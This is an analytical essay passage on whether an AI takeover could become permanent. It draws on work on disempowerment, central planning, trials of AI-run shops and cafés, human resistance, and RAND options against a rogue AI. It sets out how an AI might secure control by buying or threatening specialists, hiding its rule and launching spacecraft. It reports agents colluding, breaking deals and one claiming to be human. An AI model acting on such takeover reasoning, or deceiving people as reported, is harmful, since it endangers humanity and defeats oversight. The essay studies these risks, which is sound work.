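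In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson writes that a world government could preserve itself more easily because it would face no outside threats, but that it might promise more than it could deliver. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on the same blog, he says a world government of the kinds we know today probably would not last long. He worries more about a competent one with bad goals, which might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. A capable misaligned AI would fit that description better than any government in history.

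### Every earlier ruler expected to last

A simpler objection is that people have believed in permanent rule many times and have always been wrong. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of gods other than the sun disc and built monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion returned and Egyptians pulled down many of the monuments.

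Laplace's rule of succession is a rule of thumb that can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. If none of 324 premodern states turned out to be permanent, the rule puts the chance that the next one will be at 1 in 326. To raise that to even odds, the special features of an AI regime would have to be about 325 times more likely to appear in a permanent regime than in a temporary one. Nobody has tested the arguments that these features would make a regime permanent, so they are weak support for a ratio that large.

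MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. He compares history to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles into a slot. The comparison shows only that a long period of change can end. It would support permanence if we knew that history had something like the friction that slows the ball, and people dispute that. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) identifies MacAskill's idea that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity" as one of three contentious claims his argument rests on.

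A better reply is that the causes have changed. All 324 of those states had mortal rulers and depended on human soldiers. Centuries of failed attempts to build a heavier-than-air flying machine stopped being a good guide once engines became light enough. The telegraph did not make empires last longer, though it must also have looked like an answer to their old problems. It helped rulers give orders, but they still needed people to obey. Loyal AI agents would be the first technology to remove that need, so the historical record is weak evidence about a regime that has them, though it remains good evidence about an AI regime that still depends on human workers or on AI systems it cannot fully trust.

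### Lasting effects without a lasting ruler

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He uses it for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. Nobody has to hold power forever to have such an effect. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have had one, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the institutions that follow embody a recognisable version of the founders' ideas.

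He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, though this is a personal estimate with no calculation behind it. He attributes less than half of that reduction, or under a sixth of the total variance, to human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He attributes most of the rest of the reduction to what humans do with AI that obeys them, such as using it to enforce a constitution or a treaty indefinitely.

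His discussion of space may matter most for an AI takeover. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies we can still reach. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets there first could keep them. An AI that ruled the Earth for only a few decades might have time to launch such craft. People who then overthrew it would regain the Earth but have little chance of catching up with the craft.

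## World-scale control: how much is needed and how hard it is to exercise

An AI could become extremely powerful without ruling anyone. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. An AI with its own mines and robots on an uninhabited continent might have enormous power-to but no power over people.

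Bales, a philosopher, also distinguishes three ways people could lose power. Domination means someone holds illegitimate power over them. A basketball coach who sets the training with the team's consent and for its benefit has power over the players but does not dominate them. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build a decent life, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

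Humanity could suffer disenfranchisement, the last of these, without the others. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and decide everything that happens there. The claim that AI rule would be permanent and world-scale is mainly a claim about disenfranchisement, which could last forever even if everyone had enough to eat.

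Bales shows that humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained it, because "power" has two senses. Anyone who gains illegitimate power over another person disempowers that person. But someone can gain power-to, the ability to achieve their goals, without disempowering anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain years of life. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power, including Carlsmith's, concern power-to, since they rest on the usefulness of things like money and technology for almost any goal. The conclusion that humans would lose out requires the further premise that an AI would use its power to rule people or would take things they need.

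### When an AI would bother to rule people

By ruling people, an AI could use their labour and stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. These reasons for ruling apply only in a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not control people, and a much stronger one would gain little from doing so, because it would do every job better itself and have nothing to fear from them.

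If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through a range where they can overpower humanity but still need or fear it. But this range may not exist, because AI might stop needing or fearing people before it can overpower them. Bales also considers whether an AI would dominate people while in this range and leave them alone afterwards.

An AI with no use for people might still want the land and energy they live on, so people would not be safe just because they were too weak to matter. How much the AI took would depend on its goals. A trading system's goal is broad if it is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, and narrow if it is only to advise on one trade within the next minute, which requires few resources. A broad enough goal would give an AI reason to take almost everything, to work people as hard as it could, and to treat even slight interference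 as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such goals. He adds that many systems with modest goals could together take what people need.

An AI that needed human labour might do better to pay for it than to take it by force. If it used force, people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with others. Suppose forced labour is worth 100 units to the AI and paid labour is worth 70. If trying to enslave people carried a 40% risk that the AI would be destroyed, force would be worth only 60 on average, so the AI would trade. But it could spend ten years buying labour and building robots, then attack once the risk had fallen to 5%. Trade can also be a means of control, a complaint critics have made about the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road Initiative.

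Bales concludes that AI power could disempower humans in several ways, but that the most radical kinds require extremely strong AI power. The AI systems would have to be far more capable than people, have broad goals and pursue power without limit. If those conditions hold, he thinks the case made by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, is relatively strong, but he finds the existing arguments for the conditions speculative. For most of the paper he also grants that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and won't care about human welfare. Anyone who doubts either assumption has further reason to doubt radical disempowerment.

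### Running everything or vetoing a few things

Like Bostrom's singleton, an AI ruler could leave most human affairs alone and stop only the activities that threatened its position. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would have to control military capability, attempts to escape its reach, and possibly the spread of some ideas.

Military capability includes defences, because a group that could hold off the ruler would end its dominance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that building up such capability would be easy to detect even with little surveillance. If the ruler had copies around the world, rebels would have to cause worldwide destruction to destroy it. Any civilisation that wants to survive has to prevent attacks on that scale, so the need to prevent them is not specific to AI rule.

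Escape matters because people who left for another part of space could build a civilisation there and return to threaten the ruler. This danger would mostly disappear once the ruler had claimed every resource within reach. Ideas would be much less of a threat than they are to human dictators, because a ruler with loyal AI agents would not need public support. It might still have to suppress arguments that could change its agents' goals, or knowledge of how to build an AI better than its own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think neither is likely to be a problem, though they call their whole discussion of the minimum control needed speculative.

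Vetoing a few activities takes far fewer people than governing. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries with a few hundred inspectors. Such a system can still fail, as it did when North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI ruler could use force where the agency can only report a violation, but a single failure might harm it much more than it would harm the agency.

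The veto might also become harder to enforce. If training a dangerous rival AI took 100,000 chips in the year of the takeover, and better methods halved this number every year, about 100 chips would be enough after ten years. A group could hide those in an ordinary building. The ruler would have to search more and more places, stop research on AI methods everywhere, or stay so far ahead that a rival of that strength no longer mattered. A regime that interfered very little at first could become intrusive just to stay as secure as it was.

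An AI that wanted only to be left alone might just need the power to veto a few decisions, but one that wanted spacecraft, or as many paperclips as possible, would also have to organise production on a huge scale.

### What a central ruler can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason for doubting that anyone can run an economy from the centre. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows facts about a particular place and moment, such as which machine is idle this week. Most of this knowledge never appears in statistics. Later writers in his tradition stress that people can't put some of it into words. For example, a welder may know that a joint is sound without being able to explain how they know.

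Hayek argued that prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage. A planner who abolished prices would have to collect this knowledge and then work out what everyone should do.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi examined how hard it is to calculate a plan for an economy in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. With standard methods, the time needed to find the best plan grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of quantities in it. If a computer could plan for 12 million products in one second, it would take about a thousand years to plan for a thousand times as many. A machine a million times faster would need about nine hours. A good enough plan would take much less work than the best possible one, so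 the amount of calculation may not stop a very capable AI.

Economists disagree about whether AI also solves the problem of scattered knowledge. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local know-how into information that a central owner can hold and process, which would favour larger and more centralised organisations. In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde had argued against reviving central planning. He thinks machine learning needs more data than many economic decisions provide, and that people change their behaviour in response to the planner's rules. For example, a factory manager who expects a higher quota has a reason to understate what the factory can produce.

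An AI with many fast copies would escape part of this difficulty. It could put a copy in charge of every factory, and copies that shared its goals would have no reason to lie about quotas. They would still need people's cooperation to learn what people wanted or how they did their jobs. If machines did all the work, the copies would hold most of the local knowledge, and the AI could apply Hayek's solution inside its own organisation by letting them trade with one another at internal prices.

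An AI that didn't care about consumers would also have an easier planning problem than the Soviet Union. In 1943, the American government steered much of its war production by allocating three metals (steel, copper and aluminium) and left firms to work out most of the details. An AI that mainly wanted chips, robots and power stations might manage by allocating a similarly small number of materials.

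*AGI and Lock-in* argues more simply that China already administers nearly a fifth of humanity, and that no fundamental barrier seems to prevent a government from covering the rest. This is a good answer to the claim that the world has too many people to govern, but a less convincing answer to Hayek. China leaves most prices to markets, and its local governments do about 85% of public spending, so a world ruler that followed its example would be delegating most of the work.

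James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) examines what happens when states override local knowledge. It argues that states simplify what they govern so that they can count, tax and control it. From the late eighteenth century, for example, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which made it easy to calculate how much timber a forest would yield. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy.

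Scott thinks schemes like this become disasters for people when planners are very confident in their designs, an authoritarian state is willing to impose them, and the public is too weak to resist. An AI that had just taken over the world might fit this description better than any government he studied. It could keep a separate record of every tree, so it would have less need to simplify. But it would still have to choose what to measure, and like the foresters, it could leave out something it didn't know was important.

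A ruler can govern badly and stay in power. In the 1970s, Tanzania moved about five million people into planned villages, often by force, and farming suffered. The same party, which changed its name in 1977, was still in office half a century later. If an AI's plans failed in a similar way, most of the harm would fall on its subjects, unless the failure affected something the AI depended on.

### What gets lost between ruler and ruled

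In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that a ruler who delegates loses some control at every level of the hierarchy, because each official interprets orders a little differently and has other aims. These losses compound as levels are added. If each official directs ten others, a hierarchy needs ten levels to reach eight billion people. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, the bottom level carries out only about 35% of what the ruler intended.

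| People or agents each supervisor directs | Levels needed to reach 8 billion | Intention that survives if each level keeps 90% | If each level keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 66% | 96% |

An AI hierarchy could have fewer levels than a human one and lose less at each level. Fast copies could each supervise more subordinates, and copies with the same goals would distort orders less. In this example, shared goals help more than speed, because cutting the loss at each level from 10% to 1% raises the share that gets through from 35% to 90%, even with all ten levels in place.

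Information also gets distorted as it moves up a hierarchy. In 1958, Chinese officials under pressure to report record harvests inflated their figures until the national total reached 375 million tonnes of grain, when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from the countryside as if the reports were accurate, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Loyal copies of an AI would have no career to protect and so no motive for this kind of lie, although human workers might still lie to them.

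However, copies of an AI might all misunderstand an order in the same way. A human supervisor sometimes catches a subordinate's error because the two think differently. If the supervisor and subordinate are copies of the same model, the supervisor may approve the error, and so may every copy above it.

### AI agents in charge of small businesses

Companies have begun to test how well AI agents run an organisation over weeks or months. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling items such as tungsten cubes far below cost. Claude also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

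For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better software and appointed another AI agent as its chief executive. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. The new executive may not deserve much credit for this. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

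Both agents were ready to sign an engineer's proposed contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, before a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Fixed procedures helped more than the extra layer of management. The shopkeeper's prices and delivery times became more realistic once its instructions required it to research them before answering a customer. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, also did well, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work.

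A would-be ruler should worry most about agents mistaking who is in charge. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, staff convinced the shopkeeper agent, without evidence, that their colleagues had backed one option. The agent then confused choosing a name with choosing who got the job, and announced that a human employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the experiment had to retake control. A hierarchy of agents that could make this mistake would be easy to hijack, even if every agent were loyal.

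Simulations make it easier to compare different systems. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), AI agents ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task was simple, but a full run involved more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and results varied widely between runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, as described by Epoch AI, covers a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in that year.

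In August 2026, Andon Labs published a competitive test in which three AI systems ran vending machines on the same simulated street for a year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Competition lowers profits, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the $63,000, which is an estimate of what a person could do. *MerchantBench* provides a better comparison because real people took part. Eight models ran a simulated online shop for 365 days, using data on 98,843 real products. The best combination of model and software ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

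Andon Labs has also let agents run real premises, with mixed results. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, while humans made and served the food. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the limited text the model can process at once. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

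A shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. Its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, and later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

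In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. In early December 2026, the benchmark's website showed 15 businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. They had made 12 sales in total, and all 15 had lost money, for a combined loss of $2,742.

The vending machine at Anthropic's office has done much better than Mona's café. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after a year he didn't think humans could run the machine much better. An office machine has regular customers and a narrow range of tasks, while a new café has to attract customers in a competitive city. No human manager ran a comparable café, so the poor sales at Mona's may be due as much to the location or the idea as to Mona.

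These experiments are weak evidence about an AI capable of taking over the world, which would have to plan much better than any of these agents. Anthropic also suspects that many of its agents' mistakes came from their training to be helpful, and an AI ruler would not be eager to please its subjects. The results are more relevant to an early takeover by systems like today's. Such systems might be excellent at hacking or research and still forget their own policies, which would be a serious weakness in a government.

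### Keeping the electricity on and the chips coming

An AI that took over at the end of 2026 and wanted to keep running would need electricity immediately and new chips eventually. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Their share has grown since then, but the AI could still let most of the grid fail if it kept the power stations and lines that supply its data centres working.

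Software already does much of the balancing of supply and demand on a power grid, but people repair lines after storms, replace transformers, service turbines and deliver fuel. A large gas-fired power station may have only a few dozen permanent staff, but it also relies on pipeline crews and factories that make spare parts. A nuclear reactor can typically run for 18 to 24 months before it needs new fuel. The operator then brings in hundreds of extra workers for several weeks.

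The AI would have longer to solve the chip problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed each year. At that rate, half of the AI's chips would still work after seven years without replacements. Many such faults are temporary, so the chips might last longer, but cooling equipment and power supplies would need repairs during that time.

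Making new chips requires specialised workers in many countries. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Machines in its factories already carry the silicon wafers from step to step, but people maintain the equipment and track down faults. The machines that print the finest patterns come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each contains about 100,000 parts, including German mirrors and lasers, and needs specialist engineers to install and service it. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. Much of the very pure quartz used in silicon production comes from one small town in North Carolina, where a hurricane halted mining in 2024.

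An AI that controlled only one country would have to trade for most of these things. If it controlled the whole world, it would still have to keep the workers alive and able to do their jobs, which would require farms, water, hospitals and transport. It would therefore need much of human society to keep working for as long as it needed chip engineers.

Mature robotics would change this. The table assumes robots that can do any manual job a skilled person can, including building and repairing other robots.

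| Work | What people still do in 2026 | What people would do with mature robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the grid | Oversee the software and handle emergencies | Nothing |
| Maintaining power stations and lines | Most of the manual work | Nothing |
| Supplying fuel | Operate and repair mines, wells and pipelines | Nothing |
| Designing chips | Share the work with AI | Nothing |
| Running chip factories | Maintain machines and find faults | Possibly pass on unwritten know-how at first |
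| Building and servicing chip-making machines | Precision assembly, testing and repair | Possibly pass on unwritten know-how at first |
| Making robots | Much of the assembly and most of the repairs | Nothing |

Robots in 2026 are far from this standard. Butter-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, measures how well language models can direct a robot through simple household tasks. The best model succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 95% for people. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids the problem by assuming AGI from the start.

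How long an AI would need people depends largely on how quickly robots could build more robots. If it began with 10,000 fully capable robots and the number doubled every year, it would have about 10 million after ten years. By then, at the pessimistic failure rate above, more than half of its original chips would have stopped working. If the number doubled every three months, the AI would have about 10 million robots in two and a half years. Both estimates leave out the time needed to design the first capable robots, and nobody knows how many robots a complete chip industry would need.

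During those years, the AI would be in Bales's middle range, strong enough to rule people but still in need of them. It might pay them to work. On a tiny scale, the agents that run Andon Labs' vending machines can already ask people to restock the machines for a fee, according to *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The AI could also use threats or hide that it was in charge. But until robots could replace the people who service power stations and chip factories, those people could harm it through strikes or sabotage.

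## Resistance by the human population

A ruler who depends on other people's work can fall when enough of them stop doing it. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that tyrants have only the power their subjects give them by obeying, and modern studies of resistance start from a similar idea. Workers can strike, taxpayers can refuse to pay, and officials can ignore instructions. If protests grow large enough, soldiers have to decide whether to obey an order to shoot.

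In 1980, a strike at the shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, led to an independent trade union, Solidarity. Within months it had 10 million members, about a third of the Polish workforce, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *3.5% rule*. The communist government declared martial law and banned the union, but it could not revive the economy without those workers. In 1989 it agreed to partly free elections, which Solidarity won. It helped that the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops.

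Other rulers fell faster because armed men stopped obeying. When crowds filled Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, step down, the police ignored an order to fire. Some officers later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Business owners can change sides too. In South Africa, white employers publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after waves of strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions, as the political scientist Erica Chenoweth describes in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020).

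### How often mass resistance succeeds

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or free a territory from foreign rule. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and counted as a success only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. India's struggle for independence therefore counted as only a partial success, because the British took longer to leave.

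In a book with the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) attribute the gap mainly to the size of unarmed movements. Many people who would never pick up a gun will join a strike or a boycott, so unarmed movements grow larger and more varied, and more of their members know someone in the army or the government. Chenoweth later observed that hardly any government had survived a campaign in which 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain and Brunei are exceptions, and Chenoweth calls the figure a rule of thumb. A campaign against a world ruler would need about 290 million people to reach 3.5%.

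These success rates are compatible with Svolik's finding that uprisings removed only about a tenth of the dictators who lost power by irregular means. Stephan and Chenoweth counted how campaigns ended, and many dictators never face a campaign this large.

Researchers disagree about whether nonviolence caused the higher success rate. People may choose peaceful methods when a government is already weak or reluctant to shoot, and the data omit movements that the authorities crushed before they reached 1,000 people. Chenoweth answers that the advantage remains after accounting for regime type, repression and military strength. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, found that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence, and that modest changes to the statistical models undo its main finding. They conclude that the data don't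 support a large advantage in all circumstances, not that nonviolence fails. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. In August they released a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

For an AI takeover, how often both methods failed matters more than which one worked better. Most of the 323 campaigns fell short of their goals, and all of them faced rulers who depended on human soldiers.

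Campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010, and only 8% of violent campaigns have succeeded since then. According to the Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center, governments have defeated about 90% of pro-democracy movements since 2010. Protesters have still delayed or reversed democratic decline in some places, including Guatemala, Slovakia and South Korea, but have failed in others, including Nicaragua, Venezuela and Hong Kong (Cebul, 2025, *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*).

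In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed the movements for their failures. Average participation at a campaign's peak had dropped from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and organisers relied too much on marches when strikes would have done more damage. By 2025 Chenoweth put more weight on the loyalty of security forces. Governments have learned to purge doubtful officers, train police not to hesitate and borrow troops from abroad, as Bahrain did from Saudi Arabia. Better organisation could fix the problem if it lies with the movements. But if movements fail because soldiers no longer change sides, an AI with machine soldiers would be completely protected from such defections, since its soldiers would have no relatives among the protesters.

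### Whether every ruler needs public opinion

The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that the threat of revolution constrains every government. He argued that a tyrant needs willing followers to make everyone else obey, and that the larger side wins in the long run. A revolution would therefore remove an unpopular dictator as an election removes an unpopular president, but with more bloodshed. Mises thought superior weapons could protect a minority only temporarily, because the majority would eventually get them too.

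In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) replies that this greatly overrates revolution. Mises had written in 1927 that the Bolsheviks stayed in power only because they gave up collective farming and let the peasants have the land. A year later Stalin began forcing the peasants onto collective farms. By 1933 private farming had almost disappeared and millions had died, yet Stalin ruled for another twenty years.

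Caplan's explanation is that people can want a ruler gone without being willing to fight him. In an example he borrows from Gordon Tullock, one more rebel raises the chance of a successful revolution from 53.278% to 53.279%, a gain of 1 in 100,000. If joining also carried a 1% risk of death, it would be worthwhile only for someone who valued the revolution a thousand times as highly as their own life. Dictators can further discourage rebellion by punishing whoever acts first. Even if victory were certain, most people would put up with a great deal of misrule before accepting a 10% chance of dying in the fight.

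Caplan is right that hated rulers can last for decades, but Tullock's reasoning understates the chance of a popular revolution by making it look almost impossible. He wrote in 1987 that he had never come across a clear-cut case of one. Two years later, crowds helped bring down governments across eastern Europe. People join revolts for reasons his calculation leaves out, such as anger, faith and loyalty to friends, and the risk to each person falls as the crowd grows.

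An AI ruler would undermine the premises of Mises's argument. He assumed that a ruler's followers are people, so a minority will always have too few of them, but an AI could manufacture its own followers. It could also keep its best weapons from the majority if only its machines could build or operate them.

An AI that still needed human followers would have to care about public opinion, though it might find it easier to change people's opinions than to follow them. Caplan notes that people tend to prefer what they are used to, and that East Germans were still more hostile to free markets than West Germans after reunification. Leaders who dismantle democracy are also often popular, which Cebul considers a major obstacle to building broad movements against them. An AI that ran good hospitals and kept food cheap might have hundreds of millions of sincere supporters.

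### Resistance as the AI's need for people shrinks

An AI that had just taken power might depend on human workers and soldiers almost everywhere. As it built more robots, it might need only certain specialists, and eventually nobody. The methods that brought down human rulers would become less effective as its dependence on people declined.

| Form of resistance | AI needs people almost everywhere | AI needs some specialists | AI needs nobody |
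|---|---|---|---|
| General strike | Stops much of what the AI depends on | Hurts mainly other people unless specialists join | No effect |
| Refusing taxes or boycotting its services | Cuts its income | Matters only for what it still buys from people | No effect |
| Defection by soldiers and officials | Can bring it down | Works only in posts that machines have not filled | Nobody is left to defect |
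| Sabotage | Slow and costly to repair | Costly at a few sites | Works only if damage outpaces the robots' repairs |
| Armed revolt | Possible if soldiers change sides | Unlikely to succeed | Very unlikely to succeed |
| Hiding, and passing on skills and history | Possible | Possible | Possible if the AI leaves people alive |

An AI that needed people almost everywhere would be vulnerable if they stopped cooperating, much as the Polish government was when workers went on strike in 1980. Humans would repair its power lines, guard its data centres and carry its orders to everyone else. It would still be harder to remove than a dictator, because soldiers who changed sides in one country could seize only the copies of the AI in that country. Resistance would have to spread to most of the countries that housed the AI, as revolutions spread across Europe in 1848 and 1989.

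To resist, people would also have to know that a takeover had happened. If an AI ruled through existing governments, most people could be unaware that they were obeying it, and Christiano expects the public to have trouble telling a rogue machine from an abusive state. Few people might therefore see a reason to resist when resistance had the best chance of succeeding.

Once machines did most of the work, a general strike would do more harm to the strikers and their neighbours than to the AI. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the advancing Allied armies. The German occupiers brought in their own staff to run the trains they needed and blocked food shipments to the western cities for several weeks. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, although fuel shortages and frozen canals also contributed.

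The remaining specialists would have far more power than ordinary strikers, since a few hundred might be able to halt a chip factory. They would also find it easier to act together, because in a team of twenty, one person's refusal might change the odds of success by several percentage points, compared with a thousandth of a point in Tullock's example. Chenoweth advises movements that cannot win over the soldiers to focus on other groups whose support for the regime is weak. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth and two colleagues have found that such targeting can set off a cascade of defections even when few people take part.

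But an AI could watch a small group closely and pay it well. If it spent 1% of current world output on buying loyalty, it could pay everyone on Earth about $145 a year, or five million specialists about $240,000 a year each. It could also threaten the specialists' families, or train robots to replace the most troublesome specialists first.

An AI that did not need people would lose nothing if everyone stopped working, so people would have to resist it by force. Only 8% of violent campaigns against governments since 2010 have succeeded, even though those governments had human armies. Rebels have also often relied on foreign help. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed dozens of rebel groups, and Chenoweth suggests that armed revolts have become less common partly because this support ended. Rebels against an AI that ruled the world would have no foreign government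 to turn to, though a rival AI might help them.

Resistance would also weaken over time, as memories of self-government faded and fewer people knew how to run a power station without the AI's help.

### Cutting off an AI's electricity and equipment

People might instead try to destroy or disable what the AI runs on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers three ways the United States might act alone against a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. The US could damage electronics over wide areas with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one.

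He does not consider any of them reliable. Buildings protect much of the equipment inside them from an electromagnetic pulse, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The internet has too many alternative routes for anyone to be confident of shutting it down completely. A program built to hunt the AI might fail against a more capable opponent or escape control itself.

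The damage to people could also be enormous. Vermeer argues that such an attack makes sense only if it does more harm to the AI's plans than to humanity's ability to survive and keep fighting. Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, while water pumps, hospitals and food storage depend on much of the rest. A blackout lasting months could kill a great many people in cities, yet an AI with its own power stations and repair robots might keep running. An AI that still relied on human repair crews and chip factories would be disrupted much more, so this condition, too, is easier to meet early on.

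Narrower measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, would do less damage. Vermeer leaves these local measures out of his analysis, but he thinks they would probably be a critical part of any overall strategy. They would help most in the first hours or days, before the AI had copies in many countries and while people still controlled the buildings. He urges governments to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one.

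People might survive even a very destructive conflict. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes another RAND study from 2025, in which his team examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They found that this would be extremely difficult, though not impossible, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the species. To kill the survivors, the AI would have to keep operating without human support after society had collapsed. An AI that still needed human labour could not do this, so that need would protect people's lives as well as give them bargaining power.

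The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a ruler can take control without killing many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control this way could cause extinction later, at any pace it chose.

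The difficulty of killing everyone is weak evidence about who would be in charge. Scattered survivors could keep the species going without being able to run a power grid, let alone take one back from an AI. Allied armies freed the Dutch five years after their surrender to Germany in 1940, but nobody would be left outside a world regime to do the same.

### Whether ruler and ruled would keep evolving

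The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any oppression of a reproducing population can be permanent, because over thousands of generations both sides would change. Inherited traits that helped people evade or undermine the regime would spread, as gazelles evolve new ways of escaping cheetahs.

Miller thinks this leaves an AI with two bad options. If it stayed the same, people would eventually stumble on a weakness it could not repair. If it changed fast enough to keep up with them, its goals would change too, and the original regime would be gone. He presents this as an intuition that could easily be wrong.

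Natural selection is very slow compared with technology. If each copy of a gene variant gave people 1% more surviving children, the variant would need about 460 generations, or more than 11,000 years, to rise from 1% of the gene pool to half of it. An AI could redesign its defences thousands of times in that period. Natural selection would therefore probably not threaten a regime that lasts a thousand years, but a million years contain about 40,000 human generations, which is enough time for people to change a great deal.

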